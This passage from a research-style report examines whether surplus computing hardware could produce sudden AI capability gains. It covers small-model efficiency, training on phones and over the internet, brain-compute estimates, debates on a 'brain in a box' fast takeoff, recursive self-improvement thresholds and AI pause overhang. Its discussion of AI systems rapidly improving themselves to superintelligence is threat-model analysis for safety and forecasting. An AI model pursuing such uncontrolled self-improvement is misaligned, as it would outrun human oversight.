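If the trend continued, a 3-billion-parameter model would match today's 70-billion-parameter models after about 15 months. A phone could then run much better models without more memory, which matters while memory is scarce. But the trend is steeper than most estimates of algorithmic efficiency, and Xiao and colleagues note that it depends on the benchmarks and reference models. It is also based on the size of the finished model, not the compute used to train it, so a small model can gain density by training on much more text. Tsinghua University notes that the team develops small models for devices,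 so the team has an interest in a fast trend.

Xiao and colleagues found that pruning, which removes parameters from a trained model, and distillation usually produced models less dense than the originals, so shrinking an existing model is not enough to produce this trend.

### Where small models still fail

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that small models can learn skills more efficiently but cannot compress facts in the same way. A better training method might let a model with fewer parameters learn a general way to solve equations. But the founding year of an obscure museum doesn't follow from anything else, so the model has to store it.

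Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure. Among 93 open models, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. For models of the same size, accuracy changed by 0.0013 a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicted 0.0129.

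Li's result shows that the densing law doesn't extend to obscure facts. He considers this a refutation of the law, but the law describes average performance on five benchmarks, most of which test reasoning or programming. His result also suggests an advantage for Apple's approach, because in mixture-of-experts models the total number of parameters predicted factual knowledge better than the number in use. A 20-billion-parameter model in flash may therefore contain more factual knowledge than a 3-billion-parameter model in memory. A phone with an internet connection can also look facts up.

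Small models also struggle with tasks that take many steps. Gemma's E2B gets 70 per cent of the 31B model's score on MMLU-Pro but only about a third of its score on τ²-bench's retail tasks, where Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page lists 29.4 per cent for E2B and 86.4 per cent for the larger model. Errors add up over a long task. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes ten steps in a row 82 per cent of the time. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, that falls to 35 per cent.

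Benchmark scores probably make small models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer than benchmarks measure. In its table, a 4-billion-parameter model from Tencent scored 61 per cent on GPQA Diamond, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of October 2024. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52 per cent to Claude's 77, so anyone who saw only the GPQA score would badly overestimate the model. Tuning for GPQA could explain the difference, but written-out reasoning may also help more on one test than the other.

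### Training on a phone

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. The much bigger difference is the number of tokens. An answer might have a few hundred, while developers train models on trillions. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts GPT-4 among the models that took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, roughly the estimated peak speed of an iPhone 17, this would take:

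2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 10¹³ seconds, or about 317,000 years

Training a small model on a phone is also impractical. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 285 years on the same phone. The CM-5, the leading supercomputer of 1993, would have needed about 9,600 years at its Linpack speed. Given the trained weights, however, it had enough computing speed and memory to run the model at up to ten tokens a second, though exchanging results between processors would have slowed it somewhat.

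A phone can adjust a model that somebody else has trained. Geyko and colleagues adjusted a 3-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 17 Pro. Ordinary training stores each parameter with its gradient and two further values, which would take about 24 GB at 16 bits per value. They instead kept the model fixed at 4 bits per parameter and trained only an adapter, a set of added weights equal to a fraction of a per cent of the model. This needed 4.1 GB of memory for examples of up to 1,024 tokens.

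The phone trained adapters to predict how a particular person would rate products, using that person's earlier reviews. Training on a history of 405 reviews used about half a battery charge, and a history of 987 drained a full battery before training finished. The adapters improved predictions as much as those trained on a server. Within minutes, heat cut the training speed to about half, and pauses did not restore it.

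Their measurements also support the figure of 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s used in the calculation above. Training took about 0.01 seconds per token. Adapter training needs about 4 FLOP per parameter, and recomputing results to save memory adds another 2, so each token takes about 18 billion FLOP. The phone was therefore running at roughly 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s. At that speed, it would still take over 300 years to process a trillion tokens.

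### Why idle phones don't add up to a data centre

At 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, about 1.2 million phones could do GPT-4's training computation in 100 days if they never had to wait for one another. Manufacturers shipped about a thousand times that many phones in 2025 alone.

In the simplest method of training across many computers, each has its own copy of the model and must send out its gradients after every batch of examples, which is slow over a home connection. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, training a 671-billion-parameter model this way would take 5,000 years. Exchanging updates in under ten minutes would limit the model to 600 million parameters.

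Researchers have found ways to send much less data. DiLoCo, introduced in 2023, lets each computer train separately for up to 500 steps before sharing its changes, with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with the number of computers. Going from one to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5, and Epoch AI's simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 computers would need six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result. Extending that extrapolation to a million phones gives a factor of about 15.

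DiLoCo also needs a full copy of the model on every computer, so phones can't use it to train large models. Other methods split the model so that each device holds only some of its layers, but the devices must then pass intermediate results back and forth. The company Pluralis compressed these results up to 100-fold and trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on volunteers' computers.

One of the largest finished projects, INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Its computers worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a similar amount of compute. The largest runs of this kind used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

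Epoch AI nevertheless expects that training much larger models over the internet is technically feasible, but it doubts that developers can gather enough hardware. The most successful volunteer computing project, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, it would take 100 days to provide about as much compute as GPT-4's training used, and the largest AI data centres are now more than a hundred times faster. Matching one of them would take about 150 million phones, even if no computing power were lost in coordinating them.

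The computing power used in distributed training has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. At those rates, distributed training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks that is unlikely, because past volunteer projects and the Bitcoin network suggest that it could use only 30 to 3,000 times more computing power than it does now. Phones would also be harder to recruit than the computers in these projects. On the iPhone that Geyko and colleagues tested, training stopped within seconds if the app left the foreground, so the owner could not use the phone for anything else during training.

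### Using known capabilities and finding new ones

Better phones mainly help spread capabilities already developed in data centres. Once a small model exists, millions of people can copy it and run it privately or without an internet connection. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* treats the short lag on consumer hardware as a reason to expect that companies will struggle to keep an advantage based on any fixed level of ability. The short lag also makes harmful capabilities difficult to contain once they appear in a model that anyone can download, which is the kind of overhang that worries McAleese.

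Devices can help develop new capabilities. Researchers can test ideas on a gaming GPU, as they did with AlexNet, though they would miss efficiency gains that appear only in large models. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at problems, also suits scattered computers better than ordinary training does. Most of the work is generating attempts, and the computers doing this need regularly updated copies of the model but don't have to exchange gradients.

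The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way for INTELLECT-2. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. Phones could in principle generate attempts too, but only for much smaller models, because INTELLECT-2's 32 billion parameters take up 16 GB at 4 bits each. A data centre would probably still have to train those smaller models first.

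## Whether surplus hardware makes sudden gains likely

Existing machines probably do enough arithmetic to run a human-level AI, but that alone would not make a gain sudden. The full argument has four premises:

1. Existing hardware could run human-level AI if people knew the right method.
2. One or a few insights could supply that method.
3. People could quickly turn the hardware over to it.
4. Many copies, or much larger versions, would then add up to a large jump in capability.

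The conclusion depends on all four. Even if each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that they are all true would be only about 41 per cent.

### How much arithmetic would be enough

The human brain is the only system known to have human abilities, so most estimates of the computing power those abilities require start with the brain. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts on how many FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He wrote the study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

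He gives most weight to a method that counts the brain's signals. Nerve cells send electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. If 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each carry 0.1 to 1 spike a second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith compares this range with other estimates. One scales up from AI systems that imitate part of the brain, such as the visual cortex. Another sets an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that computing physically requires. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and that there is a less than 10 per cent chance that it requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. The table converts these speeds into machines, using the CM-5's Linpack speed, 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for an iPhone, and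 the price of AI chips at the end of 2025.

| FLOP/s | CM-5s | iPhones | Cost in AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 170 | 5 | $110 |
| 10¹⁵ | 17,000 | 500 | $11,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1.7 million | 50,000 | $1.1 million |
| 10²¹ | 17 billion | 500 million | $11 billion |

By these figures, a lack of computing power no longer rules out human-level AI. The largest companies could supply even the amount in the last row, though only for a copy or two of such a system.

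Carlsmith assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, so the estimate does not mean that 500 iPhones could do a person's thinking. He warns that arithmetic is often not the real limit. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses, which is the memory of more than 800,000 iPhones. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. An AI might need far less memory, because it doesn't have to copy the brain synapse by synapse, but nobody knows how much less.

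Carlsmith also leaves open how hard the software would be to create, including how much compute its training would take. One image network he cites uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. But if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, thirty years of learning take about 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4's training took. On that estimate, developers already have enough compute to train a system that learns as efficiently as a brain, but they would first have to find out how to build one.

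In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming computer with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AGI as capable and as fast as a human. He assumes that the AGI's builders have already spent a few years making their method more efficient. He regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit on the computing speed required, and the card performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

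A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepts its count of the brain's signals but objects that graphics cards run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way from the brain. The brain stores memory and computes in the same place, while a graphics card has to fetch every number from memory, so memory bandwidth could limit the card long before arithmetic speed did.

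### One insight or many steps

Eliezer Yudkowsky long argued that an AI could go from unimpressive to superintelligent (far better than humans at almost everything) within days, weeks or perhaps months. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the typical scenario as a "brain in a box in a basement", where a small team with very little hardware builds a system that then rapidly improves itself. Byrnes doesn't think the self-improvement is necessary, but he accepts much of the rest. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's language models lack and that somebody will eventually find.

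His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which is made of about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure. He thinks the cortex uses more or less one general learning method. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans used this same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which had an obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

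Byrnes guesses that a system based on such a method could learn from scratch with less than a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. PaLM, Google's model of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One RTX 4090 running at peak speed could perform a thousandth of that in about eleven months. Byrnes thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, puts millions of person-years of research between those two points.

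One objection is that if such a method existed, somebody would probably have found it already. Byrnes associates this objection with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who, like the economist Robin Hanson, expects progress to come in many small steps. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely improve suddenly in ways that were possible years earlier, though he notes exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, to argue that a solution can be hard to find and still turn out to be simple.

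*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses video games to argue that programmers catch up with new hardware quickly. Every few years a new machine made new methods possible, and programmers didn't need decades to explore them. They long ago got all they could from the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, and even the cleverest programming couldn't make it run a modern game engine.

Chess suggests that more software improvements can remain undiscovered, since a 1994 desktop computer could have run a champion-level program that nobody then knew how to write. But programmers took over twenty years to develop such a program, improving it gradually while computers became much faster, so nobody experienced a sudden jump.

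In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter called Ryan makes a stronger objection. He argues that somebody will have a less efficient version of the method before anyone has the complete one. Developers will run that version on large clusters and perhaps combine it with language models, so its benefits will start to appear early. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

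Ryan suggests that AI might first match top human experts while needing 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime. By Carlsmith's central figure, that is about 10²⁷ FLOP, or 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4, so only the richest developers could attempt it. Closing the thousandfold gap through better algorithms alone would take about seven years if they cut the compute needed 2.7-fold each year, four years at 6-fold, or 20 months at 60-fold. Byrnes's 30 person-years could be one year's work for a team of 30. How sudden the change would be therefore depends largely on how inefficient the method is when it first becomes useful.

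Byrnes replies that a half-finished version would do nothing that language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was almost complete. He says researchers could then fill in the details from some 100,000 existing papers on the brain. Ryan doubts that a simple idea leads to such quick results. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developers needed many years of research to build one.

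Other commenters disagree about whether the brain's evolution makes sudden AI gains less likely. Evolution works by small changes, so the brain's method should consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. But someone who copies the brain piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, as with a steam engine. A rat's brain might also contain all the important insights already, in which case a researcher who had copied one would only need to make it bigger.

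Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero took a long time to reach the level of a skilled human, but soon went far beyond that level. Ryan estimates how much compute it took to go from skilled human play to far beyond it, measuring skill in standard deviations. A player two standard deviations above the average is better than about 98 per cent of players.

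By his rough estimate, AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Going from a skilled player's level to far above the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI at the level of top humans more generally, he expects only 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate applied throughout, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute takes two to three and a half years to grow 30- to 300-fold, but more than six to grow 40,000-fold.

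The history of algorithms supports Ryan, because most of the measured improvements came in small steps, and even the efficiency gain from transformers grew only as developers scaled up. Byrnes can fairly reply that none of these improvements involved a method as different as the one he expects. His case then rests mostly on the brain, which shows that efficient learning is possible but not that people will discover it all at once.

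### Who controls the surplus

A surplus can also be money not yet spent on chips. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, cost an estimated $5 million in computing to train. At the time, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and about another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. Some observers concluded that the industry was already in an overhang and that models 100 times larger might follow within months.

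Nine months later, nobody had announced one. At the estimated price, $5 million would have bought 500 Nvidia V100 chips, which could do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year at 30 trillion FLOP/s each. GPT-4 took about 40 times as much compute and came out nearly three years after GPT-3. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the compute in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, or about 60-fold over the same period. The unspent money therefore produced no visible jump above the trend.

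The people who controlled the budgets first had to be convinced that larger models were worth the cost. The chips weren't readily available, either. GPT-3's chips came to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a project 100 times as large would have taken a whole quarter's supply.

Heavy spending since then has used up much of the spare capacity, and memory is now in short supply. A developer who now wanted to train on 100 times as much hardware would probably have to wait for new factories, data centres and power supplies, even with enough money. Some of the chips' capacity is also wasted. If they run at 30 per cent of their peak, perfect software would make them a little over three times as fast, but developers have every reason to use each improvement as they find it, so the gain would probably be gradual.

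The chips that companies have bought are mostly in use for training models, serving customers or running experiments. A company that discovered a much better method could drop some of this work and quickly switch its own cluster to the new method. An outside team would have to rent machines or persuade an owner to lend them, which would take longer and might reveal the discovery.

Byrnes's scenario largely avoids this problem because his method needs little hardware. He expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, and that existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. If each AI needed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, running 100 million of them would take chips worth about $114 billion at late-2025 prices. The same chips would run only 10 million at Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

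Who can use the surplus also depends on how efficient the method is. If it runs on a gaming card, the surplus includes millions of home computers. If its first useful version needs 10²⁷ FLOP of training, only a few companies have the hardware, and home computers would be unable to replace it because the connections between them are too slow.

### What many copies would add

The number of copies a developer can run straight after training follows from the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for generating text. If a model has *N* parameters and trains on *D* tokens, the same computation afterwards produces:

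6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* tokens

The cluster that trained a model can generate three times as many tokens as the model trained on, in the time the training took. If a model trains on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, the cluster can produce 30 trillion tokens over the next 100 days, or about 3.5 million a second. That is enough for nearly 350,000 copies running continuously at 10 tokens a second each.

The model's size cancels out of this estimate because a larger model needs proportionally more computation both to train and to run. In practice, limited memory bandwidth would lower the number of copies. If running the model were a third as efficient as training it, about 115,000 copies could run. Reasoning before each answer reduces the number of answers much further. At 10,000 tokens per answer, even the full 3.5 million tokens a second would yield only about 350 answers a second.

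The increase is also smaller when the model is trained mostly by reinforcement learning, because copies of it are already running during training. If four-fifths of a cluster is already generating text, as in INTELLECT-2, switching the rest to that task raises output by only a quarter.

Running more copies of a model helps most when a job divides into independent parts or the results are easy to check. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem and a computer can recognise a correct solution, 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include one. If its chance is one in 100,000, 1,000 attempts will succeed only about 1 per cent of the time. A better model that solves the problem half the time would need only a few attempts. When nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, extra attempts may only add confusion.

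The developer could instead use spare hardware to train a larger model. The formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the gain. In their units, fivefold annual growth in training compute raises capability by about 0.27 a year, and better algorithms raise it by about 0.30. A thousandfold increase in compute alone would raise it by 1.16, or about two years of normal progress. The estimate depends on how strongly extra compute helps, but the higher and lower values they found for particular model families still give a range of 1.5 to 2.3 years.

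Two years of progress at once would be a serious shock to anyone who had planned for gradual change. It would not take AI from useless to superhuman unless ordinary progress would have done so within two years, and training the larger model would take time. A bigger jump would require an unusually efficient new method as well as spare hardware.

### Precedents in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for similar surpluses. He looked for steady improvement, then a pause, then a rapid return to the old trend. He counted only pauses with an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and concluded that there were no good examples.

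The closest case was the land speed record. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and substantial progress resumed only in 1963. In the intervening years, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and record speeds rose very quickly for two years. They did not quite reach the pre-war trend, and progress then stalled again.

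Heninger notes that few people put much money into the land speed record. If it had mattered more, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and the record would have risen more smoothly. This counts against a large hardware surplus in AI today, because companies have strong reasons to try any promising use of their chips.

He also considered alcohol in the United States after Prohibition, but could not find comparable prices from before and after the ban. Consumption was lower afterwards, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Commenters on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* discussed the US navy between the world wars as another possible case. One replied that navy size depends mostly on international tensions, and that other great powers' navies showed no such pattern.

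Heninger was testing what might happen after a ban on AI development, so he excluded pauses that ended because someone found a better design. The excluded cases are closer to the argument about a missing insight. Progress in optical cables slowed because the next generation needed three changes at once, then sped up. Particle accelerators went through similar periods as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them. Late insights can therefore bring rapid gains, although in optical cables those gains only returned progress to its earlier trend.

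AlexNet is a near-precedent in AI for a sudden gain from surplus hardware. It used cheap gaming chips, much as the record-breaking car used an aircraft engine. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a large margin, but earlier work on such chips had already set records, so people who followed that work had some warning.

None of the technologies in Heninger's search can be copied as easily as software. Somebody has to build every jet car and lay every cable, while a developer can quickly load a trained model onto thousands of machines. His search is therefore better evidence about how often insights produce sudden improvements than about how quickly an AI improvement could spread.

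### AI that speeds up its own development

A sudden gain might also come from AI systems that do AI research. They could find better algorithms for existing machines, which would lead to AI systems that are better at research and can find still better algorithms. This is the "software intelligence explosion" that Forethought considers. It requires AI systems good enough at research for each improvement to help produce the next, but it doesn't require an undiscovered core of intelligence.

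MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case on how much thinking AI can do. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast. That implies roughly 25-fold growth each year. If AI did 1 per cent as much research as people do now, it would do a quarter as much after one year and over six times as much after two. They conclude that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

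Much of that growth comes from more hardware. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better training algorithms give about a threefold improvement a year, and cites an informal estimate from Anthropic of another threefold from improvements made after the main training. With hardware fixed, the combined gain would be at most ninefold a year, compared with about 40-fold when compute also grows 4.5-fold. It would probably be smaller, because researchers use growing amounts of compute to find better algorithms.

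Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out when the process would feed on itself. His condition depends on one number:

*R* = *χa* ÷ *σ*

Here *a* is how much a small improvement in AI could raise the productivity of further AI research, *χ* is the share of that benefit that survives testing and other obstacles, and *σ* is how much harder progress becomes as AI improves. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round if *R* is above 1, and to a smaller one if *R* is below 1. Burtsev reports that Cunningham and colleagues independently found a closely related threshold using an economic method.

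Suppose an improvement could make research 6 per cent more productive, but only half of that benefit survives, while further progress becomes 4 per cent harder. *R* is then 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. An extra unit of progress leads to another 0.75, then 0.56, and so on. The gains shrink towards zero, and the total approaches 4 units, including the first. If 80 per cent of the benefit survives, *R* rises to 1.2 and each round is bigger than the last.

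Extra hardware does not change *R* in Burtsev's basic model. It speeds up research but also uses up the easier improvements sooner, and the two effects cancel out in the ratio. A laboratory with a huge surplus of chips could therefore make rapid progress without its improvements becoming self-reinforcing. If *R* were just above 1, a laboratory might at first look no different from any other.

The time needed to turn an improvement into a working successor also limits the pace. In the model, an amplifying effect grows no faster than (ln *R*) ÷ *τ*, where *τ* is the length of a development cycle, no matter how much research a laboratory does at once. With *R* at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect takes almost two years to double. A two-month cycle would cut that to under eight months. A jump within days would need a much higher *R* or extremely short cycles.

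Self-amplifying progress can also end on its own as improvements become harder to find. Burtsev illustrates this with a scale on which current AI is at 0, AGI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of the present kind of AI at 1. In his example, *σ* is 2 divided by the remaining distance to the limit. If *χa* stays at 5, *R* falls from 2.5 at the start to 1.25 at AGI, then drops below 1 just past 0.6, well short of superintelligence. Progress could continue after that, and a major discovery could move the limit further away.

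Several laboratories might cross the threshold together even if none could alone. Suppose two each have an *R* of 0.6 from their own work and a further 0.5 from the other's improvements, through published research or shared tools. Their combined value is 1.1, so improvements grow as the laboratories build on each other's work.

Nobody has yet measured *R*. As Burtsev points out, existing tests measure how well AI does parts of research, but not how much a better AI researcher speeds up the development of the next one. His scenarios show what would follow from different values of *R* and are not forecasts.

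The need to run experiments may keep *R* low. Burtsev lists a laboratory's capacity for experiments, along with human review, among the bottlenecks that could prevent research gains from reaching the next system. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect slower progress in fields that depend on expensive or slow experiments. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 for thinking and programming and 40 for training runs. If AI researchers made the thinking and programming instantaneous, the project would still take 40 days, making it two and a half times as fast. If they also used half of the laboratory's chips, the training runs would take 80 days, and the project would finish only 20 days sooner than it would have without them.

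Better algorithms can ease this bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If they cut it to a third, the 40 days of training runs would take about 13, and AI researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully. But some algorithms save compute only in large models. A laboratory with fixed hardware can run many small experiments or a few large ones, so a rapid software-driven gain would require the results of small experiments to be a reliable guide to what works at full size.

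## Whether pausing AI training would build up an overhang

If developers stopped large training runs for two years and then started again, the first new models could jump ahead by two months to two years of ordinary progress. The size of the jump depends mostly on how many chips developers buy and how much research they do during the pause. Some opponents of a pause fear a jump near the upper end of this range, because a sudden gain is harder to manage than the same gain spread over two years.

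### The argument in 2023

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023, argues that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to adapt. According to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, many at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. They expected an early arrival to make slow improvement more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

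One commenter found this confusing, reasoning that if AGI arrived soon, developers would not yet have used all the compute they could buy, so the overhang would be large. Another explained that after a ten-year delay, computers might be so much better that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first commenter replied that ten years of steady work is very different from stopping for ten years and then building AGI almost at once. A third pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, was raising money to make more AI chips, which would increase any overhang. This may cast doubt on Altman's motives without refuting the argument.

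In the same document, however, OpenAI supports agreements to limit how fast the compute for new models grows, and expects that slowing down at critical moments will be important.

Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause could build up an overhang. Belrose expected governments to restrict AI training but not chip research, because GPUs have many other uses. If GPU speed per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If the pause then ended all at once, developers could immediately use the better hardware to train much more powerful models.

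Belrose considers such jumps dangerous because researchers make AI safer by trial and error. When each model is only slightly more powerful than the last, they can use well-tested older models to help check the new one. After a jump, they would have less time to find faults, and their tested models would be much weaker than the new one.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats unspent money, better chips and better software as separate reserves that AI systems could draw on once they can do research. In the model, if AGI is close, pausing work on software efficiency leaves more improvements for those systems to find quickly, which raises the maximum speed of their progress. Raising investment has a similar effect because it pays for more AI researchers at the start.

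### A two-year pause in numbers

Frontier training compute normally grows about fivefold a year. If better algorithms also make each unit of compute 2.7 times as effective each year, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, effective compute normally grows by a factor of 5 × 2.7 = 13.5 a year.

Suppose a pause stops the largest runs for two years, and chips get cheaper but nothing else changes. At 1.3 times a year, the same money then buys 1.3² = 1.69 times as much computing power. To compare this with ordinary progress, we can use logarithms:

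12 months × ln 1.69 ÷ ln 13.5 = 2.4 months

Developers would probably keep buying chips during a pause. Suppose a developer starts with one year's purchases, spends the same sum after one year and again after two, and keeps all its chips. If the same sum buys 30% more computing power each year, the developer ends up with 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 ≈ 4 times its original computing power. If its spending instead keeps growing fast enough for the compute available to one training run to rise fivefold a year, that compute grows by a factor of 5² = 25 over the two years. Better algorithms would multiply this by a further 2.7² ≈ 7.3 over the same period, for a combined gain of about 182 times.

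| What continues during the pause | Growth in effective compute | Size of the jump in ordinary progress | Delay that remains after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips get cheaper | 1.7-fold | 2 months | 22 months |
| Developers also spend a fixed sum on chips each year | 4-fold | 6 months | 18 months |
| Spending on chips grows as before | 25-fold | 15 months | 9 months |
| Algorithms also improve as before | 182-fold | 24 months | None |

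The last row shows the strongest version of the overhang argument, in which the pause gains no time and two years of progress arrive at once. Even then, the new model is no better than the one developers would have had by that time without a pause. In every row, a bigger jump means a shorter remaining delay, so a critic who says a pause would cause a full two-year jump and a supporter who says it would cause a full two-year delay can't both be right.

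Belrose's figures for cheaper hardware imply a 16-fold rise over a ten-year pause, which is what frontier training compute normally gains in about 21 months. A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* gets a 64-fold rise after only three years by assuming three new generations of Nvidia cards, each four times as good as the last. Epoch AI's measured rates of 1.3 to 1.49 times a year would give a rise of between 2.2-fold and 3.3-fold over the same three years. At those rates, cheaper chips alone would not produce a dangerous jump after a short pause.

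### Whether the chips would keep coming

The largest hardware figure in the table assumes that companies would raise their chip budgets as if the pause didn't exist. But much of today's chip production exists because AI companies want to train and run better models. In *yams's Shortform*, a LessWrong user calls the overhang argument "~indefensible" now that AI progress has sped up chip manufacture so much. According to a reply, companies are also trying to build and restart nuclear power plants to supply new data centres. On this view, much of the hardware that the argument expects to accumulate during a pause would not be built without continued AI development.

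This objection is stronger for a long pause than a short one. Chip factories take years to build, and some cloud companies have secured their memory supplies well in advance, so many of the chips already on order would still arrive during a two-year pause.

If the rules stopped only the largest training runs, companies could still use chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, then switch them to large training runs when the rules changed. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimates that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 GPUs for training but can run on about eight. Companies could therefore accumulate a lot of hardware to meet demand for existing models, even if nobody expected to train a bigger one soon.

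A government could also limit the chips. In the same piece, Stein-Perlman says the overhang argument clearly doesn't apply to policies that make compute more expensive. Belrose would reply that such limits are politically unrealistic, which is a fair objection to a ban on all chip research. A narrower limit on purchases of large data-centre chips could keep the hardware surplus close to the value in the first row of the table, even while chip designs improved.

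### Catching up or resuming at the old pace

Stein-Perlman's essay identifies the assumptions on which the two sides disagree. In one simple model, the level of progress that developers could reach keeps rising during a pause, and they catch up to it as soon as they can. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate, so a two-year pause leaves developers permanently two years behind where they would have been. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models but does not know where.

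Whether a pause would build up an overhang depends partly on how much developers learn from each large run. A developer with enough chips to train a GPT-4-sized model in 2018 would have had to use 2018 methods, and the result would have been weaker than GPT-4. Likewise, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better if the developer completed one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some improvements save compute only at large scale supports this, because researchers can't easily test those improvements while large runs are banned.

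Stein-Perlman adds that AI progress leads to more AI progress, because better models bring in revenue, attract staff and investors, generate useful data about how people use them, and help with the research itself. A pause would weaken these effects, so progress is less likely to catch up fully afterward than a calculation based on chips alone suggests.

Some methods would still improve during a pause. The commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* notes that much of the progress in running language models faster comes from hobbyists rather than work on the largest models. If algorithms improved at half their usual rate while developers spent a fixed sum on chips each year, effective compute would grow about 11-fold during a two-year pause. That would make up 11 months of the delay, leaving 13. This outcome seems more plausible than either simple model's, though nobody has measured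 how much a pause would slow algorithmic research.

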